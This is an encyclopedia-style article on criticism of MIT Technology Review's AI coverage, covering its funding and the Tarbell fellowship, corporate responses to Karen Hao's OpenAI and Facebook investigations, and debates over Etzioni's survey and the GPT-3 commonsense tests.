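# Reception and criticism of MIT Technology Review's AI reporting

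## The magazine, its AI coverage and the people who judge it

*MIT Technology Review* is an American magazine and website about new technology. It was founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1899, and MIT still owns all of it. Its editor in chief is Mat Honan. It was one of the first general-interest outlets to investigate artificial intelligence companies. Karen Hao, then on its staff, wrote a critical profile of OpenAI in 2020 and an investigation of Facebook's AI work in 2021. More recently the magazine has argued that people expect too much of AI, most openly in Hype Correction, a set of articles from December 2025. Companies, researchers, campaigners and other journalists have reached conflicting judgments of this work. Some of their disagreements are about facts, but many arise because critics want different things from coverage or treat an outsider's opinion piece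 as the magazine's own reporting.

MIT owns the magazine and has laboratories that work on AI, which raises the question of whether the university influences the coverage. According to MIT Technology Review's *Editorial guidelines*, the magazine is a nonprofit company and MIT does not influence its coverage "in any way". Several directors, including the chair of the board, are senior officers of MIT. The board oversees the finances and advises the chief executive and senior staff. But the alumni association pays for the alumni edition, and the university's News Office supplies some of its articles. All of this is the magazine's own account, and it doesn't show whether everyone has followed the rule against MIT's influence.

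The magazine's staff has changed during the years critics have been judging its AI coverage. Gideon Lichfield, listed as editor in chief on an older staff list in MIT Technology Review's *Our mission*, ran the magazine when it published the OpenAI profile. Honan was editor in chief in October 2026, when a new print editor introduced herself in a letter to readers. *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor, Previews "Impossible Ideas" Issue* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the letter. Hao has left the magazine. Praise for the investigations of 2020 and 2021 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an essay from 2025, and the investigations are not discredited if that essay is bad.

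Under the newsroom's rules, reporters should send the subject of a controversial story a "no surprises" letter before it runs, setting out every allegation and finding of fact. An outside fact checker who took no part in the reporting or editing checks every feature and investigation. Shorter news stories get an outside check only if they are technically complex or sensitive. Otherwise the reporter checks the work, and an editor may do some light checking. So where the staff followed the rules, a company that objects to an investigation had a chance to correct it before publication.

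### Four kinds of article

Staff reporting is news or investigation by the magazine's own journalists, based on interviews, documents and observation, such as *Power Hungry*, a 2025 package on AI and energy. In a staff essay, one of those journalists argues for a position, as the senior editor Will Douglas Heaven did in the essay that led Hype Correction. An outside opinion piece presents the view of an author who is not on the staff. In 2016, for example, the magazine ran an article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Some weeks later it ran a rebuttal by the researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell.

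Sponsored content is advertising in the form of an article or report. In 2023, for example, the magazine's custom-content arm, Insights, produced a report, sponsored by the software company Databricks, on what chief information officers thought of generative AI. Such pieces can appear alongside the journalism on the home page, in newsletters and in the print magazine. Under MIT Technology Review's guidelines, they must carry a label and the sponsor's name, the publisher approves their subject, and the editorial staff are not involved.

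Which criticisms are fair depends on the kind of article. A critic can fault a piece of reporting for getting a fact wrong or for leaving out a source the reporter should have called. An essay can also be faulted for arguing badly, even if all its facts are right. The magazine is responsible for choosing to publish an outside opinion piece and for any factual errors in it, but hardly for its thesis. The two 2016 articles contradict each other, so nobody could hold both against the magazine as its own opinion. Yet a reader who finds either one through a search engine sees "MIT" at the top and may well take it for the institution's verdict.

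Other outlets also blur the different kinds of article. In *MIT Technology Review Highlights AI-Designed Viruses and Limits of AI Reasoning* (2026), Newsroom America wrote that the magazine had "reported that large language models do not reason". This claim about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is a disputed thesis. Newsroom America named no author for it, so readers could not tell whether it came from a reporter, a staff essayist or an outside contributor. The summary also attributed to the magazine the view that "breathless claims" about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, collapse under scrutiny.

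### Who pays for the work

The magazine sells individual and group subscriptions, as well as site licences for large organisations, according to an older MIT Technology Review help page, *How Can We Help?* It also sells advertising and runs conferences. The largest, EmTech Future, took place on the MIT campus and online from 29 September to 1 October 2026, and MIT Technology Review (2026) called it a reimagined version of its flagship event.

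Commercial income of this kind brings its own pressures. On its events site, MIT Technology Review describes its audience as people who believe "that technology can solve hard problems, grow prosperity, and expand human possibilities", and promises them access to the most innovative companies in the world. Its events staff would therefore like to host executives from some of the companies that its reporters ought to examine. The guidelines bar advertising staff from trying to influence coverage, and sponsors cannot read an article before it appears. But the magazine concedes that, as a business, it considers whether the broad topics of special issues and packages will appeal to advertisers. If this income affects the coverage at all, it presumably makes it more optimistic, or steers it towards subjects that technology companies like to be associated with.

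### The Tarbell fellowship

The funding that has caused a public argument is philanthropic, and its critics fear a bias in the other direction. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays the salaries of reporters who work in other organisations' newsrooms. *MIT Technology Review* was a host in 2025 (Chris Roush, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, 2026), and the reporter Michelle Kim came to the magazine through the programme. Fellows now train for three months and then report for nine, and all but the most senior earn salaries of $75,000 to $120,000 (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). Tarbell interviews candidates before the newsrooms do.

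The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has also supported the magazine through its grants. In a 2025 appeal to donors, it listed *Power Hungry* among the projects they had funded. Each grant was between $1,000 and $15,000, much less than a salary.

Nearly all of Tarbell's own money comes from donors who worry about severe harm from advanced AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's receipts since 2022 at about $26.0 million. Of that, $23.1 million (89 per cent) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave $150,000. The total is probably a little low, because Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center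 for AI Journalism* lists several donors missing from the database, among them the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, without amounts.

OpenAI has objected to the arrangement at another outlet, NBC News. In the autumn of 2025 a Tarbell fellow there reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Max Tani (2025) wrote for the news site Semafor that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story but did not dispute the reporting. The complaint therefore gives no reason to think that the story was wrong. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor, and NBC added a disclosure. NBC was right to do so, because although the institute has supplied less than 1 per cent of Tarbell's known funds, a reader would want to know that a group in the story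 had helped to pay the reporter.

Crosson replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting because the company would not address the findings. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of The Verge told Tani that the fellows answered to editors there, not to Tarbell. Tani credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement before publishing any of that person's work.

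Two conservative outlets have gone further. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and concluded that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The review gives no counts and does not compare the articles with what other AI reporters in the same newsrooms were writing. Its list of suspect topics also includes deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which many people with no interest in human extinction complain about. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the newsletter Dossier, is more hostile in tone but makes the better argument. It contends that a funder that chooses which reporters and pitches to pay for exercises editorial power before anyone has written a word, so a promise not to touch the copy does not address the problem.

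Tarbell responds to this worry on its website by saying that it selects for journalistic skill and understanding of AI, not ideology. The newsrooms also conduct their own interviews, which provide a further check. Neither fully removes the worry, because Tarbell openly wants coverage to change. In its appeal to donors, it says that newsrooms fail to treat AI with enough urgency, partly because journalists are sceptical that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or endanger society.

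Dossier lists *MIT Technology Review* among the hosts but cites nothing that its fellow wrote, the Examiner does not name the magazine, and no known complaint from a company concerns Kim. The magazine also published Hype Correction the same year it was a host, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tarbell's donors had bought its outlook. The funding may still have had a subtler effect, since a newsroom with one more salaried AI reporter, or a grant for an energy package, will cover some things it would otherwise have skipped. The magazine's published guidelines, which are abridged from its internal ones, contain detailed rules on gifts, shares and paid travel but none on reporters whose salaries an outside charity pays.

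Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of the fellows had interviewed, wrote beneath Tarbell's appeal that they had read the papers and made fewer factual errors than the journalists he usually dealt with. He was also recommending a $10,000 donation at the time.

AI companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI has backed several programmes for local news, including a fellowship with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism that began in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Tarbell is increasing its funding too. It has pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, with a new fund that will make grants directly to newsrooms, according to Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026).

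### What the judges want, and what their judgments can show

AI companies want coverage that is accurate about their products and does them no harm, but an accurate story can still be damaging. Because a company has a stake in how an investigation is received, its response is useful mostly for the details it gives. If the company names a specific error, anyone can look into it. If it concedes a point against its own interest, the concession is strong evidence. A general charge of unfairness mainly shows that the story hurt the company. Silence is weaker evidence than it seems, even after a "no surprises" letter, because lawyers often advise it.

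AI ethics researchers study harms that AI does now, such as bias, poor labour conditions and the concentration of power, and they want reporters to cover these harms. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, holds a similar view. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, which announced its 2026–27 fellowships, the Center contrasted reporting on the "real and current impact of AI" with the "inevitability and extinction narratives" that it accused large technology companies of pushing. It also accused the companies of capturing the media through grants. The Examiner makes nearly the same allegation against the donors on the opposite side.

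AI safety advocates work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's goals fairly represent what many of them want from the press. It wants reporters to hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments, expose lobbying, recognise early warning signs and treat AI as at least as urgent as climate change. An article that plays down talk of superintelligence may please an ethics researcher and dismay a safety advocate, but neither reaction shows whether the article is accurate.

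Outsiders can usually check criticism from either camp, which gives it an advantage over a company's complaint. An expert who thinks an article misdescribes an experiment can point to the paper, which anyone can read, even if the expert is a rival of the people in the story or has long been committed to one side. Criticism of forecasts is harder to check, because when a critic calls an article too sceptical about what AI will do in five years, there may be no evidence yet.

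Other journalists care about sourcing, independence and disclosure, and they know from experience how a reporter gets a story. They also compete with the magazine, hire its staff and sit on prize juries. A prize shows that the jurors admired the work based on the material they had, but juries do not ordinarily report the story again. Some prizes recognise a journalist rather than a story. The ASME Next award that Hao won in 2022, which the Social Science Research Council's *Karen Hao* records, honours young magazine journalists, so it is not evidence that any single article is sound. A citation by a legislator or scholar shows that the person found the article useful, but it does not establish that the article is correct, because people cite mistaken articles too.

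## How companies responded to its investigations

OpenAI and Facebook both invited Karen Hao to write about their AI work, and both disliked what she wrote. OpenAI kept its complaints almost entirely internal and stopped talking to her, while Facebook's executives argued with her on Twitter within days.

### OpenAI and the profile of 2020

In August 2019 OpenAI let Hao spend three days at its San Francisco office. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit that promised to build AGI for everyone's benefit, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it two weeks before her visit. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access.

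Hao told Carole Cadwalladr, in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026), that OpenAI had tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met, which she would have expected of a company but not of a nonprofit that claimed to be transparent. Early in her first meeting, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI in particular, and Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao concluded that OpenAI's leaders could not explain what they were doing, although there are more charitable explanations for a long pause before such a big question.

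*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) drew on the visit, some internal documents and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. The article opens with an annual staff vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half the laboratory bet on the next 15 years. Its central finding was that OpenAI did not behave in private as it described itself in public. It reported that competition and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that OpenAI had become "obsessed" with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

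Documents and interviews can establish that an organisation keeps secrets it once promised not to keep, but calling it obsessed with secrecy is a judgment. Much of the later argument was about such judgments, which other outlets put more strongly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) described the profile as a portrait of a company "buckling under the weight of its grand ambition".

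Most of what is public about OpenAI's reaction comes from Hao herself, in *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI* (2025), an extract from her book *Empire of AI*. Before her profile of the company came out in February 2020, OpenAI warned its staff not to talk to her. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board two years earlier, responded to the profile with three tweets. He wrote that OpenAI should be more open, that he had no control over it and little insight into it, and that his confidence in Dario Amodei, who then led its research, was "not high" on safety. The third tweet called for regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, including his own company Tesla. Musk's agreement does little to corroborate the profile, since he said he had little insight into OpenAI.

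Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then emailed the staff. He called the article "clearly bad" but accepted one criticism as fair, namely that OpenAI's reputation had diverged from its reality. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue. The email supports the profile more strongly than anything Musk wrote, because Altman had no reason to flatter Hao in a message to his own employees and the criticism he accepted is close to her central finding. His anger about the leak also implies that the documents were genuine.

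The public knows of the email only through Hao, and her accounts of it differ. Her 2025 extract quotes the email and is safer to rely on than the paraphrase she gave Cadwalladr a year later. In that paraphrase, Altman also warned that the profile would hurt fundraising, a worry that does not appear in the extract. Hao also told Cadwalladr that he urged staff to keep their heads down and prove the reporter wrong, because a public fight would draw more attention to the profile.

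That strategy would explain why no public rebuttal from OpenAI has played much part in the argument. In an interview with Hao, Big Think said the company had "quite a few comments" on the 2020 article but did not say what they were. According to The Nation (2025), OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years and later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters for her book. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's only response to the book had been a post in which Altman recommended two of the three books about him, the two he had taken part in.

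Cutting off a reporter doesn't show that her facts are wrong, but it can affect what she writes next. Hao had to rely on people willing to talk without the company's approval, who may be unhappier than their colleagues. She interviewed more than 260 people for the book, which reduces the risk of a skewed picture but doesn't remove it. Hao believes that companies use access to reward friendly coverage, and that losing it freed her from that pressure. Losing access probably did free her in this way, but it probably also made her sources less representative.

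### Readers who disliked the tone

People outside OpenAI were more willing to attack the profile in public. Some did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophe from advanced AI. The first post in the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)* endorsed the view of Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers and a past critic of OpenAI. He thought the article had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit", meaning that it revealed nothing bad enough to justify that tone.

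One commenter went further, accusing Hao of stabbing OpenAI in the back and advising people not to trust her in future. Another suspected that an editor had made the headline and tone harsher, and warned against singling out one journalist for a common practice. A third agreed that the tone was more accusing than the content but defended two of the article's points. The first was that an organisation called OpenAI should expect people to want openness, since most of them would not know that its charter had changed. The second was that OpenAI exaggerated. It had held back its language model GPT-2 with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release", and its announcement of the Microsoft investment had spoken of building AGI without qualifying this as an "attempt" or a "hope". Someone replied that critics made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars,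 which is true but does not excuse any of them.

The critics in this discussion thought the profile lacked proportion, but they did not name a false statement in it. Their complaint has some force, because a laboratory that becomes more secretive as it grows is hardly a scandal. Such secrecy is less ordinary when the laboratory has used its openness to ask for public trust and money. Hao has said that she was "quite nice" to OpenAI. Readers who disagree about how much the promise of openness mattered will also disagree about whether she was.

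### What Musk v. Altman settled

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle the profile's central claim, that the company had abandoned its ideals, because the jury found that he had sued too late. Musk had alleged that OpenAI betrayed its original mission by adding a for-profit arm. The May 2026 verdict ended the case, although he promised to appeal, PBS reported.

The trial made private material public, including emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to The Ringer (2026), old tweets, emails and term sheets showed that Musk had his grievance long before the legal deadlines of two and three years. Musk testified that he came to his realisation slowly, in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His 2020 tweet about openness fits The Ringer's earlier timing better. But wanting a laboratory to be more open is a milder complaint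 than saying that its leaders stole a charity, and establishing when Musk's grievance began does not show that it was justified.

OpenAI's other founders said Musk had known of their plans all along. Even if he did, that would not contradict the profile, which was about how OpenAI's conduct differed from what it told the public.

### Facebook and the investigation of 2021

Facebook's case began in much the same way. In the spring of 2020, Ari Entin, who handled communications for Facebook's AI work, asked Hao whether she would like a deeper look at that work. She chose to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had created some of the company's first algorithms for targeting advertisements and now led its Responsible AI team. Over nine months of reporting, the article became an investigation of what that team did not do, and Hao (2021) published it as *How Facebook got addicted to spreading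 misinformation*.

Facebook uses machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from data, to choose the posts and groups it shows people. Engineers test each new model on a small fraction of users and discard it if likes, comments and shares fall too far. Hao argued that because people engage most with outrageous material, models chosen this way also favour misinformation and extremism. She cited an internal presentation from 2016, first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to which 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools. A former researcher told her that his team had found in "study after study" that models built to maximise engagement increased polarisation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had published a chart in 2018 showing that engagement rises as a post comes closer to breaking Facebook's rules.

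Quiñonero's team worked instead on the tendency of algorithms to treat some groups of people worse than others. Hao accepted that this was a real problem, but she wrote that no team at Facebook had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation, and she blamed Zuckerberg's desire for growth. Work on bias helped to fend off regulation and Republican complaints that Facebook suppressed conservatives, whereas a serious effort to limit misinformation would have reduced engagement.

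Her most damaging example concerned the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice-president. Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, a fair model would flag more conservative posts if conservatives posted more misinformation than liberals. According to a former researcher, members of Kaplan's team instead demanded that models affect both sides equally. They once blocked a model for detecting false medical claims, even though it had clearly cut the audience for anti-vaccine campaigns, and insisted on a change that the researcher thought made it useless.

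Facebook responded before publication, and the article includes five replies from its spokespeople. In one, a spokesperson denied that growth or the prospect of regulation had motivated the company's work on bias: "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do."

The loudest response afterwards came from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. "Apparently, one can write about AI fairness without paying attention to journalistic fairness," he tweeted, as quoted by The Next Web (2021) in an article that openly sides with Hao. He told her the piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". In the official reply, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer called the article's core narrative incorrect but did not try to dispute the facts it reported, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat added that Hao and her editor had reviewed LeCun's claims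 and found no factual error.

Hao responded at length on an Earwolf podcast, *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021). By her account, Schroepfer first objected that the article might convince people that AI bias did not matter and discourage them from working on it. He then complained to the journalist Casey Newton that, of all Facebook's teams, Hao should not have attacked this one. Hao replied that she had not attacked it. The article supports her on this point, since it presents Quiñonero as sincere and his colleagues as well-meaning people to whom management had given far too little support.

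Hao also took the response as confirmation of her reporting, because Schroepfer had said nothing that undermined it and former employees had told her that executives speak up only when they feel threatened. But the fact that he replied doesn't support her reporting, since an executive may reply to an article because it is true, because it is false and damaging, or because his staff are upset. He disputed none of the reported facts, which does offer some support.

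### The disputed facts

By 25 March 2021, two weeks after publication, the magazine had corrected the article. One line had suggested that Kaplan himself used Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team's tool for comparing a model's accuracy across groups of users, and a note at the end stated that he had not. The magazine maintained that members of his team had used the notion of fairness to demand the retraining of misinformation models. The note also clarified when one of the team's directors had joined Facebook. The errors were small, but the magazine's fact-checking missed them, so VentureBeat's report that a review had found no mistakes does not establish that the whole article was accurate.

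Facebook has more or less conceded that the team was missing but disputed that this matters. A spokesperson told Hao that several teams shared the work because having a single team is "not how the company operates". Yet Schroepfer had told her in an earlier interview that Facebook creates a dedicated team when an area is important and poorly defined. The company, by then renamed Meta, gave a similar answer when Senator Chris Coons asked in a written question about the article who was responsible for the effect of ranking on misinformation. "This work is not centralized within one team," Meta (2023) wrote, and it listed content reviewers, engineers, policy staff and outside fact-checkers among those involved. Most of the answer concerned finding, labelling and removing bad posts, although elsewhere in the letter Meta explained that it also shows people less of the misinformation that fact-checkers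 have identified. Hao was therefore right that no single team had the job, but whether that amounts to neglect depends on how well the various teams did it, which the letter doesn't show.

Coons also asked which metrics Facebook used to set its product teams' goals and pay. Hao had reported that the company still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. Meta answered that its evaluations were "holistic" and covered safety as well as engagement. It said it would not count a team as successful if engagement and harmful content rose together. Meta did not list the metrics, so its answer is hard to test.

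Facebook denied some smaller claims more directly. A former researcher had dismissed its system for spotting people about to livestream a suicide as closer to a publicity stunt. Facebook replied that the team had since succeeded in predicting who was at risk and had increased welfare checks. It published no figures on accuracy or on how many checks involved real emergencies, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Its spokesperson could find no documentation for another proposal, to show less depressing material to vulnerable users, but this falls short of a denial. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team would not comment on the record about retraining models like the blocked vaccine detector.

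### The disputed motives

Facebook's firmest denials concerned its reasons for focusing on bias, and on this point the article claims more than its evidence supports. Hao stated as fact that the Responsible AI team stayed focused on bias because Kaplan and Zuckerberg worried about alienating conservatives. Her main evidence was a meeting on 20 September 2018, when Zuckerberg questioned Quiñonero about bias for the first time, three weeks after President Donald Trump had tweeted #StopTheBias. She was more careful in interviews. On the Earwolf podcast, she said Facebook had never admitted that the meeting dealt with anti-conservative bias, but that the timing was "just so perfect". She told Hickey, in *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*, that she was not sure Zuckerberg and Quiñonero had explicitly discussed the subject. In both interviews she also said the meeting came about a week after the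 tweet, not the three weeks shown by the article's dates, which makes the coincidence look more striking.

The inference is still reasonable, because Facebook was under political pressure. But the company had other reasons to work on bias, including a government lawsuit over housing advertisements, and these weaken the claim that politics explains the choice. The article similarly says that Kaplan's team interfered "countless other times", and supports this with a handful of cases from *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. A spokesperson for the team called them individual instances that the newspapers had mischaracterised. Several cases reported by three newspapers do suggest a habit, though "countless" is an exaggeration.

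Beyond his tweets about fairness, LeCun specifically complained that the article misdescribed how Facebook ranks content, Quiñonero's role and how Quiñonero's group operated, according to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. He could fairly object to the line under the headline, which calls Quiñonero "the man who built" the company's algorithms. But the body of the article describes a much larger effort, in which the news feed team adopted techniques Quiñonero had developed for advertising.

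LeCun also argued that polarisation had begun rising in the United States before Facebook existed, and had fallen in many other countries where people use Facebook just as much. If he is right, Facebook is unlikely to be the main cause of American polarisation. It could still have worsened it, and the comparison is irrelevant to whether managers blocked work against misinformation. In the same exchange, he conceded that Facebook had acted too slowly in Myanmar, where hate speech on the platform had contributed to the persecution of the Rohingya minority.

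*Social Engagement vs. Social Good* also criticized the article for including little about Facebook's efforts to detect and remove harmful posts. AI had flagged about 95 per cent of the hate speech that the company removed between July and September 2020. More coverage of this work would have made the article fairer. But the figure is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes any hate speech that Facebook failed to remove, and Hao had argued that the recommendation systems would keep promoting those posts.

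### The documents of September 2021

Six months later *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing a series based on internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. The series reported that Facebook had ignored its own researchers' advice in its drive for growth, according to CJR's *Facebook goes on the offensive against critical reporting* (2021). Hao had alleged much the same about the work of individual teams. She relied heavily on former employees, many of them anonymous, so independent support from documents makes her account considerably more credible.

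The *Columbia Journalism Review* article supports only the general pattern. It doesn't mention the vaccine detector or the September 2018 meeting, and a company can ignore its researchers for the sake of growth without choosing its work on bias for political reasons.

Facebook again focused on motives. Nick Clegg, its vice-president of global affairs, accused the *Journal* of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company's leaders and employees, and called the allegation that it systematically ignored inconvenient research "just plain false". An unsigned company post added that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that Facebook had spent more than $13 billion on protecting users. A former executive calculated that the spending was about 4 per cent of revenue. These figures do not show what managers did when a safety measure threatened engagement.

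### Comparing the two cases

Facebook, now Meta, denied more than OpenAI did, and did so publicly. It also obtained two small changes to the text, and OpenAI is not known to have asked for any. Neither company has shown the main factual finding against it to be wrong, and each has conceded part of it. Meta's concession is easier to rely on because the company made it in writing to the Senate and anyone can read it. Altman's was franker, but the public knows of it through the reporter he was complaining about. The claim about the vaccine detector, probably the gravest in either article, has not been denied or documented and still depends on one unnamed researcher's account.

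## Charges of hype and of excessive scepticism

The companies mostly objected to how the magazine portrayed them. Researchers object more to how it describes AI, and they disagree about whether it oversells or undersells the technology. In 2019 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused the magazine of overselling AI, and less than a year later he co-wrote an article for it that others thought undersold AI.

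### The three-body problem

In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (The Gradient, 2019), Marcus complained that even prestigious outlets "such as Technology Review" had overreported at least two papers on the use of neural networks in physics. He gave details of only one, on the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects, such as stars, will move under one another's gravity. The report he objected to had announced that a neural network "solves the three-body problem 100 million times faster" than conventional methods.

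According to Marcus, the network approximated the answer rather than solving the problem in the classical sense. It handled only a simplified version with two degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) instead of the usual ten, and with three objects of equal mass. If he is right, "solves" was misleading, although a very fast approximation could still be useful to astronomers.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already published a critique of the story in the magazine *Nautilus*. Marcus suspected that the original had at least 75 times as many readers as the critique, but this was a guess based on how often a different claim and its correction were retweeted.

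Two stories are too few to show that the magazine habitually exaggerates, and Marcus did not single it out. He also criticised *The Economist*, which had described a language model's answers as "unedited" when a journalist had picked each one from five candidates. He blamed researchers as well, for enjoying the publicity and keeping quiet about the errors. His own forecasts in the article were poor. He wrote that machines able to hold a natural conversation without human help were still a long way off, and ChatGPT appeared three years later.

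### Etzioni's survey

The charge that the magazine downplays AI goes back at least to 2016, when it published an exchange between Oren Etzioni and the researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. Etzioni objected to news coverage of *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI more intelligent than people could be catastrophic. Etzioni wanted to show that experts were less worried.

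AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and its only question was when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never happen.

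Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so by his reading 92.5 per cent of the fellows agreed with him. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, though he considers the danger serious. They added that Bostrom had asked leading researchers about consequences, and that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. They also pointed out that Etzioni could have used his own figures for a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

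That last reading also goes too far, since someone can expect a thing to happen without thinking it inevitable. But Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. A person's estimate of when something will happen doesn't show how dangerous they think it is. As Dafoe and Russell observed, nobody would ignore climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away.

Etzioni did not address this objection in his response, which was printed below theirs. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that claims about risk should rest on data. He concluded that "time will tell"; the 25-year period in his survey of the fellows ends in 2041.

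Both articles were outside opinion pieces, so Etzioni's thesis was his own, but the magazine probably wrote his headline, as publications normally do. Dafoe and Russell cited his article as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019, when AI Impacts consulted it, the magazine had apparently softened the title to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Even the milder version attributed to the fellows an opinion that Etzioni had never asked them for. To its credit, the magazine ran the rebuttal about six weeks later.

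### The tests of GPT-3

In August 2020 the magazine published another outside opinion piece, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which argued that OpenAI's new language model, GPT-3, wrote fluently but had "no idea what it's talking about". Marcus and Davis gave the model the openings of short stories to continue. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. The essay printed six such failures and concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more".

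OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results, of which they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled sensibly and did not record how many. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers not to use them as a benchmark. The magazine essay linked to the full list but did not mention the screening.

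Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 set to give its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the essay, the other run succeeded. In the other run of the table problem, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart. The essay also included a continuation that went from a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, a continuation that Marcus and Davis accepted as reasonable.

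Such inconsistency supports their warning that nobody should trust GPT-3's answers. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that the model had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, because that claim also has to explain the successes. They attributed these to GPT-3 stitching together variations on text it had seen, an explanation that could account for almost any success.

Other critics blamed the prompts. A commenter in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* argued that bad prompts and settings can hide nearly all of the model's abilities, and that critics like to share bad samples. Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection about prompts, reporting that GPT-3 got the juice problem right when they rewrote it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Stephen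 Downes, who writes about online learning, thought the essay was attacking a claim nobody had made, that GPT-3 completed the project of AI. Marcus and Davis had themselves described OpenAI's technical paper as "fairly reserved" on that question.

### Later models on the same prompts

In March 2022 the writer Gary Smith tried the table and lemonade prompts again and got sensible answers, according to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. He suspected that OpenAI was paying contractors to write those answers. OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire people to edit the model's answers, and Smith withdrew the accusation.

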